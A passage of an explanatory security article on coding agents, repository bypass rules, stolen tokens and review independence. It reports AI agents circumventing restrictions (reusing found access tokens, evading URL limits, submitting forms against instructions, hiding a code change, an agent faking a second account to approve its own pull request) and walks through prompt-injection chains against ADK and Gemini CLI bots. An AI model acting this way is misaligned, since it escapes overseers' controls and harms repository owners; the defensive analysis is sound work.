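GitHub's own coding agent got its exemption from rules requiring signed commits because it couldn't sign its commits until April 2026. The agent, Copilot coding agent (now called Copilot cloud agent), works on a task in the background and proposes its changes in a pull request. Some teams require signatures, which are cryptographic evidence of who made a commit, because the author's name on a commit is easy to fake. Safnet's *GitHub Copilot and Signed Commits* (2025) demonstrates this with a commit that looks like Copilot's work but came from the article's author. Copilot's real commits were also unsigned, so the missing signature didn't show that this one was fake.

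In June 2025, the Safnet author had to switch off the signing requirement to merge a pull request from Copilot. The author couldn't exempt Copilot alone, so the change also allowed unsigned commits from people. The author may well be right that this was worthwhile for the team, since it also relied on code review and security testing and considered signing the least of its defences.

In November 2025, GitHub announced a narrower solution in *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets*. Administrators could exempt the agent from selected rulesets while keeping the rules for people. Previously, GitHub had automatically disabled the agent in any repository with a rule the agent couldn't follow. The change was a clear improvement for a team in Safnet's position, but if a team kept signing and required review in the same ruleset, exempting Copilot from one would have exempted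 it from both.

About five months after GitHub introduced the exemption, the reason for it disappeared. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (3 April 2026) announced that the agent signs every commit and works in repositories that require signatures. It didn't mention the exemptions that administrators had already added, which remain until someone removes them.

Some of these exemptions may still be necessary, so an administrator shouldn't simply delete them all. GitHub warns in its setup guidance for companies that Copilot may not be able to follow other rules about commit metadata. The 2025 announcement gave two examples, a limit on the email addresses used in commits and a required format for commit messages. The administrator has to check which rules each ruleset contains and whether Copilot can now meet them.

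An outdated exemption for Copilot is less dangerous than it sounds. GitHub lets the agent push to only one branch per task, either a new one whose name begins with `copilot/` or the branch of an existing pull request where someone has asked for its help. The agent can't approve or merge a pull request, or push by running Git commands itself. These limits are built into the product, so they should still keep Copilot off main after an administrator has exempted it from main's rules. A release bot or third-party agent with the same exemption may have no such limits. A team that leaves Copilot's exemption in place also depends on GitHub not loosening Copilot's limits.

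### How common broad access is

Figures on this are scarce. BlueFlag Security published some in November 2026, in a report on the access that developers, automated accounts and agents hold. BlueFlag sells a product that finds and removes excessive access of this kind, so it benefits if the problem looks large. Help Net Security's *99% of repository access tokens never expire* gives these results:

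| What BlueFlag counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Repository access tokens with no expiry date | 99% |
| Repository access tokens that allow code changes | 84% |
| Repository access tokens unused for more than 90 days but not revoked | 47% |
| Developer and service accounts used by agents that have administrator permissions | 68% |
| Repositories with an unprotected main branch | 4 in 10 |
| Organisations in which administrators bypassed code review | 4 in 5 |
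| Organisations that merged code despite failed checks | 56% |

Help Net Security doesn't report how many organisations, repositories or tokens BlueFlag sampled, or how BlueFlag chose them, so the percentages can't be applied to software teams in general.

The 99 percent figure probably describes tokens that people created and stored, which are the kind a team uses when the job token fails. It can't include many installation or job tokens, because those always expire within hours. The 68 percent figure covers both service accounts and developers' own accounts, because many coding assistants work under the developer's login. It therefore doesn't show how often teams make a service account an administrator, but it does suggest that agents often have enough power to bypass or change branch rules, whichever kind of account they use.

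The figure for bypassed reviews counts organisations where administrators bypassed review, so a company where this happened once in an emergency may count the same as one where it happens daily. The unprotected main branches may matter more for agents, because an agent with write access needs no exemption to push to them.

Help Net Security's *BlueFlag Security adds controls for AI agents working under developer identities* reports BlueFlag's finding that, in more than one in five organisations, an autonomous agent had merged code with no human involved. Some of those organisations may have intended this, as Mintlify's customers do when they turn on automatic merging, but BlueFlag's figure doesn't separate them from the ones that never decided to allow it.

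## How the permission is misused: agent errors, injected instructions and stolen tokens

An exempt account can stay on a bypass list for years without causing trouble, until it makes a push that the team would have refused. The agent may decide to make that push itself, an outsider may manipulate the agent into making it, or a thief may make it directly with a stolen token. The server receives a valid credential in all three cases, but different settings prevent each one.

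The evidence on agents' own errors comes mostly from accidents during testing, and the evidence on agents steered by injected instructions comes mainly from researchers' demonstrations. Token theft has led to real attacks on thousands of repositories.

### When the agent pushes on its own judgement

Suppose a team asks an agent to release an urgent fix by the end of the day. The tests pass, but nobody is free to review the pull request, and the agent's account is exempt from review. The agent could finish the task by pushing straight to main. It may only be trying to do what the team asked, with no attacker involved.

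In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes real cases of its Claude agents overstepping, though on websites rather than in code repositories. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as persistence, meaning that when a restriction blocks the assigned task, Claude looks for a way past it and carries on.

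In one test, Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 to identify the location in a photograph. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that the model tried to use a local government's property map but had limited ability to click through web pages. It found access tokens in the website's settings file and used them to fetch the map data directly from the server. A coding agent could use a credential that a release job leaves in its working copy in much the same way.

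Anthropic limits the length of the URLs that some of its models' web-fetching tools accept, to block unwanted actions such as injection attacks. Several models got around the limits with free link-shortening services. A model may well treat such a limit as an ordinary technical obstacle, and it could treat a rejected push the same way.

Most of these cases arose in evaluations, but at least one occurred during everyday work. While a company researcher was using Mythos 5, the model found that a state agency's public dashboard gives every visitor a token and used one to query the database without paying.

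These cases don't show how often a coding agent would bypass a branch rule. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety findings on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in less than 0.01 percent of completions. A completion is a single response from the model, and a long coding task can involve hundreds. If the rate were 0.01 percent and the cases were spread evenly, about one in 50 tasks of 200 completions would contain a circumvention. The true rate could be far lower, and most circumventions would have nothing to do with the main branch. But a team that runs thousands of agent tasks a month shouldn't assume that an agent will never bypass a branch rule.

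Agents may also conceal what they have done. Anthropic has published simulated case studies of agents acting against instructions, including one that hid a code change. Researchers designed these simulations to look for failures, so they provide little evidence of how often agents act this way in ordinary use.

### Why "never push to main" is not access control

The server doesn't receive the agent's prompt, so only the agent can apply an instruction written there. The agent has to understand the instruction, recognise that it applies and then follow it. Each of these steps went wrong in the Anthropic cases.

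Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of an online form. The model submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. A coding agent could make a similar mistake by running a project's release script without realising that the script pushes to main.

In another run, Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a tip with invented information about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions forbade creating accounts and sharing personal information, among other things, but not submitting forms. An instruction never to push to main has similar gaps, because it doesn't cover merging a pull request, which also changes main, or editing the rule that protects main.

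An agent can also mistake a real system for a test environment. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet, and that it was willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. An agent that mistakes a live repository for a practice copy might decide that a rule about the main branch doesn't matter.

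Instructions are still worth writing because they probably prevent many unwanted pushes. Models also sometimes act appropriately without a specific rule. Mint reports that one unreleased Anthropic model stopped its attack when it identified the target as a real organisation. But an instruction doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it, and the team may learn that it failed only after the commit is on main.

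Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards work reliably. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports the company's view that alignment training alone may not be enough. Anthropic also uses automatic tools to detect and block such actions, and in the company's tests these stopped every reported case. That result is encouraging, though known cases are the easiest for a detector to catch.

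For a protected branch, the equivalent step is to keep the agent's account subject to the merge gate, so that the server rejects a direct push whatever the agent has concluded. This works only if the agent can't bypass the gate. Pau's release script bypassed Bitbucket's branch restrictions by turning them off through the API, and an agent with the same permission could find the same workaround. The agent's account therefore shouldn't be able to edit branch rules, and the team should keep stronger credentials out of the agent's reach.

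The wording of the task matters too. Anthropic notes that many of its cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. If an agent is told to release a fix today but the rules require an approval it can't get, it can complete the task only by working around the rules. A team can avoid this by defining the task as complete once the agent opens a pull request and requests a review.

### When an outsider steers the agent

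Prompt injection is text placed where an agent will read it and meant to be treated as an instruction. On a public repository, anyone with an account can usually open an issue (a bug report or request), and a team may have an agent that reads every new one. According to Aikido, a security company, the automation inserts the issue's text into the model's prompt, and the model may then use its tools to follow instructions in that text. The tools have whatever permissions the team gave the job. Aikido reproduced this in a private test without real tokens.

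Norm Hardy described this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using the example of a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also choose a file for its debugging output. One user chose the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no permission to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

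A confused deputy is a program that holds authority from one party and unknowingly uses it on behalf of another party who lacks that authority. Hardy preferred to have whoever names a file also supply the permission to write it. The compiler in Hardy's example could then have used its own permission to write the statistics and the user's to write the debugging output. A coding agent is harder to protect because an outsider can influence it through any text it reads, whereas the compiler's user could supply only a file name.

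In 2026, the security company Pillar Security demonstrated a modern example in the public repository for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for building agents. The weakness was in the automation around the repository and didn't affect the toolkit itself. Lisichkin (2026), in *I'll Just Call You*, describes two automated workflows:

- One workflow started whenever an outsider opened or updated an issue. Its agent analysed the text and could post a comment from an account called adk-bot.
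- The other started when an owner, member or collaborator posted a particular command as a comment. Its agent wrote code to fix the issue and opened a pull request.

The membership check was meant to keep outsiders from using the code-writing agent, but adk-bot could pass it because it was an ordinary user account and a collaborator on the repository. Lisichkin showed that text in a public issue could get the first agent to post the command as adk-bot. As The Hacker News explains, the check verified who posted the command but couldn't detect that an outsider had manipulated the account.

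The code-writing job had access to adk-bot's personal access token, a Google API key and a credential for a Google Cloud service account. Google had restricted the agent to commands from two programs, but the agent could also write files. Lisichkin found that an outsider could combine these permissions to run arbitrary code. In the demonstration, this code copied the bot's token to a server that Pillar controlled.

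The personal access token made the chain possible. If the first agent had commented with GitHub's job token, the comment would have come from the built-in Actions identity, which isn't a collaborator. Events caused by the job token also generally don't start other workflows. The team lost both protections by giving the agent a user account and a stored token.

Public evidence doesn't show whether the stolen token could have changed main. The workflow file declared write access to the repository's contents, but that setting applied only to the job token, and the job used adk-bot's token instead. Lisichkin thinks adk-bot's token was probably a classic token and says its scopes can't be confirmed from public information. It may have had only the narrower scope for public repositories, but even that scope allows code changes in a public repository like this one if the account has write permission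 there.

The account's role and the rules on main also matter. GitHub's "collaborator" label shows that an administrator has invited an account, but not whether the account has write access. adk-bot normally pushed its fixes to a fork, its own copy of the repository, and opened pull requests from there. That didn't require write access to Google's repository, though the bot may have had it.

Lisichkin reported the flaw on 5 June 2026. Google deleted the affected workflows in a patch dated 9 June. According to the patch message, the workflows processed untrusted content with broad repository credentials. Google later judged that the impact was reduced because code would have gone through another internal import and review before reaching the codebase. If so, a second check would have caught what the membership check missed, at least for code that took the usual route.

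The ADK case was a demonstration, and The Hacker News notes that it isn't evidence of use by real attackers. But other people were trying to inject instructions into the repository's agents. Lisichkin sent Google a log of their attempts, and another researcher had already made the live pull request agent print a test phrase.

To prevent the attack, Pillar recommends giving each bot a separate identity and narrower access, and requiring an authorisation signal that untrusted text can't generate. The last measure would have mattered most here, because a comment from a trusted account is a poor signal if an agent writes it from text that strangers supply. A person's approval in a logged-in browser session is better, provided the agent can't use that session.

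### Attacks on other agents' repositories

Pillar's researchers had also found a more serious route in May 2026. *My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports that a public issue could have led to a complete compromise of the repository for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. Pillar couldn't establish how far the ADK token reached, but it rated the Gemini CLI flaw at the maximum severity and said it would have let an outsider tamper with the software Google distributed.

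Elad Meged of Novee Security tested agents in the repositories of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes how Meged repeatedly recovered secrets from Anthropic's pipeline, finding another route after Anthropic fixed each flaw. Meged considers prompt injection only the delivery mechanism and locates the vulnerabilities in the software around the model, which approves a command at one stage and uses the result at a later stage without rechecking it.

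That seems right for ADK as well. A better filter might have stopped Lisichkin's issue text, but the membership check would still have accepted the next successful injection. A team should therefore work out what an agent's account could do if an outsider controlled it, and limit that first. If the account can't change main without someone else's approval, a successful injection can still produce a bad pull request, but a person has a chance to reject it.

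Real attackers have also tried prompt injection. An automated campaign called hackerbot-claw attacked public repositories in early 2026, and daily.dev lists prompt injection among its five techniques. The campaign ran its own code in at least five of its seven targets. Orca Security says that in several cases the attacker used exposed tokens for actions such as pushing commits directly and deleting releases. Those pushes may all have come from the other four techniques, which exploited the way workflows handle strangers' code, file names or branch names and don't require the victim to use an AI agent.

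In its most damaging attack, hackerbot-claw used a stolen personal access token to take over the repository of Trivy, a widely used security scanner. An attacker with such a token doesn't need to manipulate an agent.

### When someone steals the token

A thief with an agent's token can push from any computer, without the agent's software, prompt or safety training. Only the token's permissions and the platform's rules then limit what the thief can do.

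Attackers often get tokens from compromised development tools. In May 2026, an attack on the TanStack software packages exposed the GitHub credentials of a developer of Nx Console, a popular code editor extension. Attackers used that access to publish a malicious version of the extension, and a GitHub employee installed it. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub, Grafana Labs breaches traced back to TanStack supply chain compromise* (2026), the attackers then copied about 3,800 of GitHub's private repositories. Grafana Labs, another victim of the TanStack attack, quickly replaced many tokens but missed one, and the attackers used it to steal the company's code.

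Later in the year, a campaign called Gheist used stolen tokens on a much larger scale. The security company Wiz had tracked it since 15 September and published its findings on 25 October. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Wiz traced tokens to earlier attacks on software tools, including one on Trivy in March, and to logs from malware that collects saved credentials.

Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026) reports that Wiz recovered more than 13,500 planted branches from over 850 compromised accounts. The attackers' tool went through every repository a token could reach and added a workflow on a new branch. If the workflow ran, it exposed the repository's secrets to the attackers. Even strict rules on main wouldn't have prevented this. SpecterOps' branch-creation tests suggest that such rules don't stop an account with write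 permission from creating another branch.

On 28 July, before Wiz began tracking the campaign, GitHub (2026) announced that it would hold potentially malicious workflow runs in public repositories. A held run can't start until a collaborator with write access approves it through an authenticated web session. A thief who has only a token therefore can't approve the run, even if the token carries write permission.

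The hold worked well against Gheist in public repositories, where every run that Wiz examined was still waiting for approval. But GitHub doesn't apply the hold to private repositories or to GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that organisations run on their own machines, and Wiz saw the malicious workflows finish there. The attackers used the same kind of workflow in both settings, so the hold is probably why the public runs hadn't finished.

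The exposed secrets could include credentials for live services. In some enterprise organisations, the tool switched between the tokens of several users and automation accounts within minutes, and copied private repositories before planting its workflow. Hours later, someone used cloud credentials from the same organisations to look through the secrets they stored on Amazon's cloud. Wiz doesn't say how the attackers got those credentials, so Gheist's workflow may not have been the source.

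### Stolen tokens and pushes to main

A newer campaign, which Aikido named wfx-loot, put malicious commits directly on main branches. It began on 10 November 2026 and used 4,837 compromised accounts, according to Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026). The attacker first opened harmless-looking pull requests in 61,764 repositories to test whether each token had write access. Of these pull requests, 10,431 went to repositories that the account didn't own but could reach as a collaborator or through an organisation.

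iXBT's *Хакеры захватили 4837 аккаунтов GitHub и внедрили похититель секретов в тысячи репозиториев* (2026) reports that the security company SafeDep found malicious commits in 8,093 repositories. SafeDep checked only the main branches of public projects, so its count is direct evidence of unwanted pushes to main. It doesn't show how many of those branches required review.

| | Gheist | wfx-loot |
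|---|---|---|
| Compromised accounts | More than 850 | 4,837 |
| Where researchers found malicious changes | More than 13,500 new branches | Main branches of 8,093 public repositories |
| What happened to workflow runs in public repositories | GitHub held every run that Wiz examined | Aikido confirmed about 1,970 cases in which the code ran |

One of the compromised accounts belonged to a bot. iXBT's *Атака вышла за пределы GitHub* (2026) says that malicious commits under the account wdio-bot appeared in 28 repositories of WebdriverIO, a browser-testing project. If these are part of SafeDep's count, the bot's account could change main in all 28. Teams often give one service account access to many repositories because it is easier to manage, but a single stolen token then exposes all of them.

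The attacker also used the stolen accounts' write permission to forge passing status checks and get past branch protection. A required review would have been harder to bypass, since a forged status check doesn't count as a person's approval, but it wouldn't have stopped an account exempt from review.

Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos* reports about 1,970 confirmed public cases in which the malicious code ran, more than three months after GitHub introduced its hold on suspicious workflow runs. GitHub's announcement doesn't say how it identifies a suspicious run, so it's unclear why the hold didn't stop these. In most of the repositories SafeDep found, wfx-loot changed an existing workflow, whereas Gheist added a new one. One possible explanation is that GitHub may find it harder to tell a malicious edit to a familiar workflow from a normal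 one. The hold only controls whether a workflow runs, so it doesn't stop a stolen token from pushing a commit.

Cybernews reports that StepSecurity, another security company, traced some of the stolen tokens to the hosting service Fly.io's app, which developers had connected to GitHub. GitHub issues these tokens when a user connects an account, and they let the app act as that user. The installation tokens recommended for independent automation let the app act as itself instead. An agent product that connects in the same way as Fly.io's app can expose a developer's access even if the developer never creates a personal access token.

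In June 2026, GitHub released a preview of another control that could help with stolen agent tokens. It lets administrators list who may start workflows and which events may start them (GitHub, 2026). A thief acts as the token's owner, so the list helps only if the stolen account isn't on it. Developers usually need to be on the list, but a team could leave off an agent's service account if it is willing to have a person look at each change before starting the tests.

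Many owners are slow to respond to a theft. The GhostAction campaign used similar methods in September 2025, affecting 327 GitHub users and 817 repositories, according to SecurityWeek. A campaign of the same name appeared in October 2026. Aikido found that accounts caught up in the October attack were about 1,000 times more likely than others to be involved in wfx-loot, although Aikido thinks different attackers were responsible. In more than 100 repositories, wfx-loot inserted its code into workflow files that GhostAction had left behind and nobody had cleaned up.

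Revoking the stolen token stops further pushes with it, but the thief may already have copied other credentials. Wiz advises Gheist's victims to replace every secret that an affected repository could use. That may not be enough after wfx-loot, whose code could also change cloud settings so that an attacker, or a workflow in the compromised repository, could still sign in after the team replaced its secrets. The team also has to find and remove those changes in each cloud account the workflows could reach.

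## How an agent can turn two-person review into one-person review

A team can close most of the routes to main described so far by requiring a reviewed pull request from every account. Even then, the review may not involve a second person, because an agent gives its user another account to work through.

Suppose Alice, a developer, asks a coding agent to change how her company's shop calculates refunds. The main branch requires one approval. The agent writes the code and opens a pull request from its own service account, so GitHub records that account as the author. GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests, but Alice isn't the recorded author. She approves the change and merges it. This satisfies the rule because two accounts took part, but Alice alone decided what the change should do and whether it was good enough.

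GitHub's stricter setting requires approval from someone other than whoever pushed last. Alice can still approve the change under this setting, because the agent made the last push. She can also satisfy a requirement for a code owner's approval if she owns the files.

In *AI code review*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, rbren recalls that early on, the coding agent OpenHands was recorded as the creator of its pull requests, so whoever had started the agent could approve and merge the result. Many of the pull requests also sat neglected because nobody felt responsible for them. The project now has a person own every pull request, while individual commits still show which work OpenHands did.

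When Alice reviews the change, she may well catch a bug the agent introduced. But if she has misunderstood the refund policy, she will probably have the same misunderstanding when she reviews the code. And a dishonest Alice, or a thief using her login, could put anything on main.

### What makes an approver independent

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls the principle behind two-person rules separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is safer than one that needs a single key, because different people or programs can hold the keys. Then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what the lock protects. The paper's example is a bank's safe-deposit box. In the refund case, Alice has one key and gives orders to the holder of the other.

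Two-person review only works if the approver is independent of everyone who requested, wrote or can control the change. This rules out Alice, who requested it, and anyone who added commits to it. It also rules out an administrator who holds the agent's token or writes its standing instructions, even one who has never seen this pull request. If the approver is a bot, it must also be outside these people's control.

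*Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) defines two kinds of constraint for separating duties. A static constraint specifies a set of roles and a number n, at least 2, and forbids any user to hold n or more roles from the set. For example, a company might forbid anyone to hold three of the four roles involved in purchasing. A dynamic constraint applies the same kind of limit to the roles a user has active in a session. A shop worker could be authorised as both cashier and cashier supervisor but couldn't act as both at once, because that would let them approve corrections to their own cash drawer.

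For code review, the set would contain the author and approver roles, and n would be 2. A static constraint would split the team into people who write code and people who approve it, which wouldn't suit developers who review each other's work. A dynamic constraint is more flexible, but it applies to a session rather than to a particular change. Review rules on hosting platforms apply to each pull request, so Alice can approve Bob's work but not her own.

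All these rules depend on what counts as a user. Ferraiolo and colleagues define a user as a human being and, to keep the model simple, leave out machines and "intelligent autonomous agents". By that definition, Alice is the only user in the refund example and has acted in both roles. If the platform counts accounts instead, the agent is the author and Alice is the approver, so the constraint is met.

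SLSA is a set of security levels for producing software. In April 2025, SLSA (2025) reported a proposal to add two-party review to its requirements for source code, and SLSA's *Source* now includes it as Level 4. Level 4 requires two trusted persons to agree to every change to a protected branch. Either one uploads the change and the other reviews it, or both review it. They must also review anything added during the review. A trusted person is a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes, so an agent never counts as one of the two. If an agent uploads the refund change, Alice and Bob must both review it.

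SLSA lets an organisation grant a lasting exception to a "trusted robot", such as Dependabot. No one must be able to influence the robot's identity or codebase unilaterally. A coding agent with well-protected software could meet that definition and still write whatever Alice tells it to. The definition makes more sense for agents if it also covers the instructions they receive, and a team granting exceptions should read it that way.

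### GitLab makes the person the author

GitLab's agents use composite identity, a credential that names both the agent's service account and the person who started the agent. GitLab's user guide *Composite identity* explains that GitLab attributes a merge request opened by an agent to that person because it considers prompting an AI to write code equivalent, for compliance purposes, to writing it yourself. GitLab mentions SOC 2, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP as frameworks that typically forbid people to approve their own changes for release.

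GitLab's developer guide *Composite Identity* describes how this works for commits that the agent pushes with Git. Git records an author and a committer for each commit, because the person who writes a change isn't always the one who adds it to the project.

| Record | Whom it names when a person starts the agent | Effect on approval |
|---|---|---|
| Merge request author | The person | GitLab refuses the person's approval by default |
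| Git committer | The person | GitLab refuses the person's approval if the project excludes committers |
| Git author | The service account | Normally none; it shows that the agent wrote the code |

In the refund example, Alice is now the author of the merge request, and someone else has to approve it. The committer record matters when an agent works on another person's merge request. Suppose Bob opens one and Alice has her agent add a commit. Bob can't approve it because he is the author, but Alice can, unless the project bars committers from approving. That setting is optional, and a team that uses agents should turn it on.

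Even then, when GitLab signs a commit made through its API or web interface, it may replace the committer with an identity belonging to the GitLab server. The approval check then uses the Git author instead. If that is the service account, the check would exclude the agent but not Alice. GitLab has addressed one such case by keeping the person as committer when the service account rebases a merge request (replays its commits on top of newer work) through the API.

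When no person started the run, the service account is both author and committer, so the committer check doesn't exclude any person from approving the change. The developer who set up the agent and wrote its instructions could probably approve its work. A team can deal with this by requiring two approvals or by choosing approvers who have no control over the agent.

GitLab is right to treat Alice as responsible for code she asked for. But someone who writes code by hand has seen all of it, while Alice may not have read any of the agent's code. If she hasn't and Bob approves the merge request, only one of the two people involved has examined the code. Teams should therefore expect the person who started the agent to read its changes before asking for a review, even though the platform can't verify that they did.

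### GitHub discounts the requester's approval

GitHub solves the same problem for Copilot without making the person the author of the commits. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* warns users that their approval of a Copilot pull request won't count toward the required approvals, so another reviewer has to approve it. If Alice had used Copilot for the refund change, Bob would have had to approve it.

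GitHub can do this because Alice's request goes through its own product. GitHub also marks her as co-author of Copilot's commits. GitHub's *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026) announced that the automatically generated list of changes in a new release would name the requester alongside Copilot.

The rule is less clear when Copilot works on an existing pull request. GitHub says the rule applies to the user who asked Copilot to create the pull request. If Bob opened the pull request and Alice asked Copilot to add a commit, that wording doesn't cover Alice. A team can test this case by having someone in Alice's position approve a harmless change and checking whether GitHub still requires another approval.

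Copilot can also work on a schedule or in response to events, through GitHub automations. GitHub attributes the resulting pull requests to the automation's creator, who then can't approve them. This is better than GitLab's treatment of runs that nobody started, because it always excludes at least one person with control over the agent from approving its changes.

The person who created an automation may not be the person who influenced a particular change. Suppose Carol creates an automation that tries to fix each newly reported bug, and Alice writes a bug report that says exactly what code she wants. GitHub attributes the pull request to Carol, so Alice can probably approve it. By default, automations respond only to events from people with write access, and those people's approvals normally count.

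### Third-party agents and homemade bots

GitHub also supports agents from other companies, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex. GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) announced that code from these agents would go through the same automatic checks as Copilot's, for vulnerabilities, unsafe dependencies and exposed secrets. These checks don't determine who can approve the code, so a team should test whether the rule about requesters applies to a third-party agent before relying on it.

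A homemade bot is more likely to have the problem. If Alice sends it a request in Slack, the message goes to the bot's own server, and GitHub receives only a pull request from the bot's account. GitHub has no record that Alice asked for the change, so it counts her approval.

Usually the easiest solution, and the one OpenHands chose, is for the agent to push its work to a branch and for Alice to open the pull request. She is then the author and can't approve it. Alice is also the author if the agent does everything with her credential, but that arrangement hides the agent's part in the work and may give it all of her access.

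Another option is to require two approvals. Alice can then supply one and Bob the other, as SLSA requires when the uploader isn't a trusted person. But the rule applies to the whole branch, so changes that people write by hand also need two approvals, which a busy team may find hard to sustain.

A team could also add its own check. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, lists deny-self-approve, a tool that requires approval from someone who hasn't committed to the pull request, or from several people. It catches a developer who adds commits to a bot's pull request and then approves it. It may not catch Alice if she only asked for the change without committing anything. To catch her, the team would have to make the bot record who requested the change, then write a check that uses that record. The team should also accept the check's result only from a particular app, so that nobody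 can forge it.

### Bots that approve pull requests

In the refund example, a bot wrote the change and a person approved it. Review can also involve only one person when a developer writes the change and a bot approves it. A GitHub Actions workflow can approve pull requests, as Claerhout's did for Dependabot. If the developer can write or change the workflow that approves the pull request, the approval isn't independent of that developer.

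In January 2022, GitHub added a setting that stops approvals from GitHub Actions from counting towards required reviews (GitHub, 2022). Without it, a user can have a workflow approve a change and then merge it, though no other user has reviewed it. GitHub allowed these approvals by default at the time to avoid breaking existing workflows. Palo Alto Networks' *Required reviews can be bypassed using GitHub Actions* rates the weakness as high severity. Administrators should check the setting, particularly in organisations created before it was added. The setting doesn't cover approvals from other GitHub Apps or from bots' user accounts.

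Since September 2026, an AI reviewer can also provide a required approval. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced the option as a public preview. It is off by default, and repository administrators can limit it to certain file paths. New commits cancel Copilot's approval, as they do a person's. Every Copilot review now also includes an opinion on whether the pull request is ready, which doesn't count as an approval.

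Suppose an administrator turns the option on for a branch that requires one approval. Alice can write a change by hand, get Copilot's approval and merge it without another person seeing it. In 2025, GitHub said that requiring another developer's approval had built accountability into modern software. It still advises teams to have a person review the code in addition to Copilot, but this branch's rules would not require that.

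Copilot can also review its own coding agent's work. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) extended automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot cloud agent. The coding agent can't approve pull requests, but the Copilot reviewer has a separate account, so the ban on authors approving their own work might not apply to the reviewer. GitHub states that a human must review and merge the coding agent's pull requests, which suggests that Copilot's approval alone shouldn't be enough. A team should confirm this before turning on automatic reviews for bots. If Copilot's approval is enough, Alice could ask Copilot for a change and merge it with that approval, even though her own doesn't count.

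The author may also be able to influence the reviewer. GitHub explains that Copilot reads its review instructions from the branch that contains the proposed changes, not from main. This lets developers test new instructions before merging them, but it also lets a pull request change the standards Copilot applies to it. Administrators can reduce the risk by not letting Copilot approve changes to its instruction files.

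### Two agents under one owner

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, lets users set up automations that write or review code. In *Automation to auto approve PRs blocked for cursor pull requests*, a thread on its forum, a user described an automation that approved low-risk pull requests and found reviewers for riskier ones. It couldn't approve pull requests from the user's other automations because they all acted as one account, cursor[bot], and GitHub doesn't let an account approve its own pull requests.

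A reply suggested connecting the user's personal GitHub account, so that GitHub would attribute new pull requests to the user while cursor[bot] approved them. A separate GitHub App for approvals would also work. Either would meet GitHub's requirement, because each pull request's author and approver would be different accounts. But the same person would still control both automations, and could merge changes that nobody had read.

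GitLab warns that if several AI features share a service account, the same user may appear to create and review a merge request. Giving each agent its own account makes the history clearer but doesn't make the agents independent. According to a report quoted by Willison, an AI agent in a 2026 UK government test created a second account and posed as another person to endorse its own pull request.

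Two agents with different owners may still fail together. If they use the same model, the reviewer may overlook the author's mistake. A malicious instruction in a bug report could mislead both if both read the report. A second agent is still useful for finding bugs, especially if it uses a different model and sees only the code, but an independent person is a stronger safeguard against deception.

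### Automatic merging

GitHub's *Automatically merging a pull request* describes a feature that merges a pull request once it has the required reviews and passed the required checks. Automatic merging doesn't count as an approval, so it is fairly safe when an independent person has to approve the change. But if a bot supplies the only required approval, the change can reach main without any human decision.

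An agent can also push a commit after a reviewer has approved its pull request. Suppose automatic merging is on, Bob approves the pull request at 10:00, and the tests are due to finish at 10:20. At 10:10, the agent pushes another commit. GitHub turns off automatic merging when someone without write permission pushes, but the agent has write permission, so automatic merging stays on. Unless a setting cancels Bob's approval, GitHub can merge the new version once its tests pass, even though Bob never saw the last commit.

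GitHub's optional setting that cancels approvals after a new push prevents this, and any team that combines agents with automatic merging should turn it on. Requiring approval of the latest push would also make someone look at the new commit, but if a bot pushed it, that person could be Alice.

### When automated approval is worth the loss

The Cursor user wanted to stop clicking "approve" on minor documentation changes and other low-risk updates. This is reasonable because routine approvals leave reviewers less time for the changes that matter. SLSA also exempts some automated changes by trusted robots from two-person review.

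The difficulty is deciding which changes are low-risk. If an agent makes that decision, anyone who can influence the agent can influence which changes skip human review. It is safer for an administrator to set fixed limits on which files a bot may approve, because the wording of a pull request can't change them.

Even a fixed limit can be too broad. If an administrator lets a bot approve any Markdown file because documentation is often written in Markdown, the bot can also approve changes to `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions for AI agents. Such a change could affect everything the agents later write, as well as Copilot's reviews. Limiting the bot to a documentation folder would be safer, provided the folder contains no agent instructions and a mistake in the published pages would do little harm.

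Updates to libraries are harder to judge. A pull request may change only a version number, yet bring in thousands of lines of someone else's code. Copilot is a poor approver for these updates because its code reviews exclude dependency files such as `package.json` and `Gemfile.lock`. Automated tests can show whether an update breaks the product, but they may not reveal malicious code. A team could wait a few days before accepting new releases, so that others have time to discover a compromised one. It could also keep human approval for libraries that handle passwords or payments.

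Whichever updates a team chooses, it should record automated approval as an exemption from two-person review. The bot's approval counts toward the required total just as a teammate's does, so someone who later relies on that count could easily assume that a second person had read the change.

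## Limiting what the agent's credential can reach

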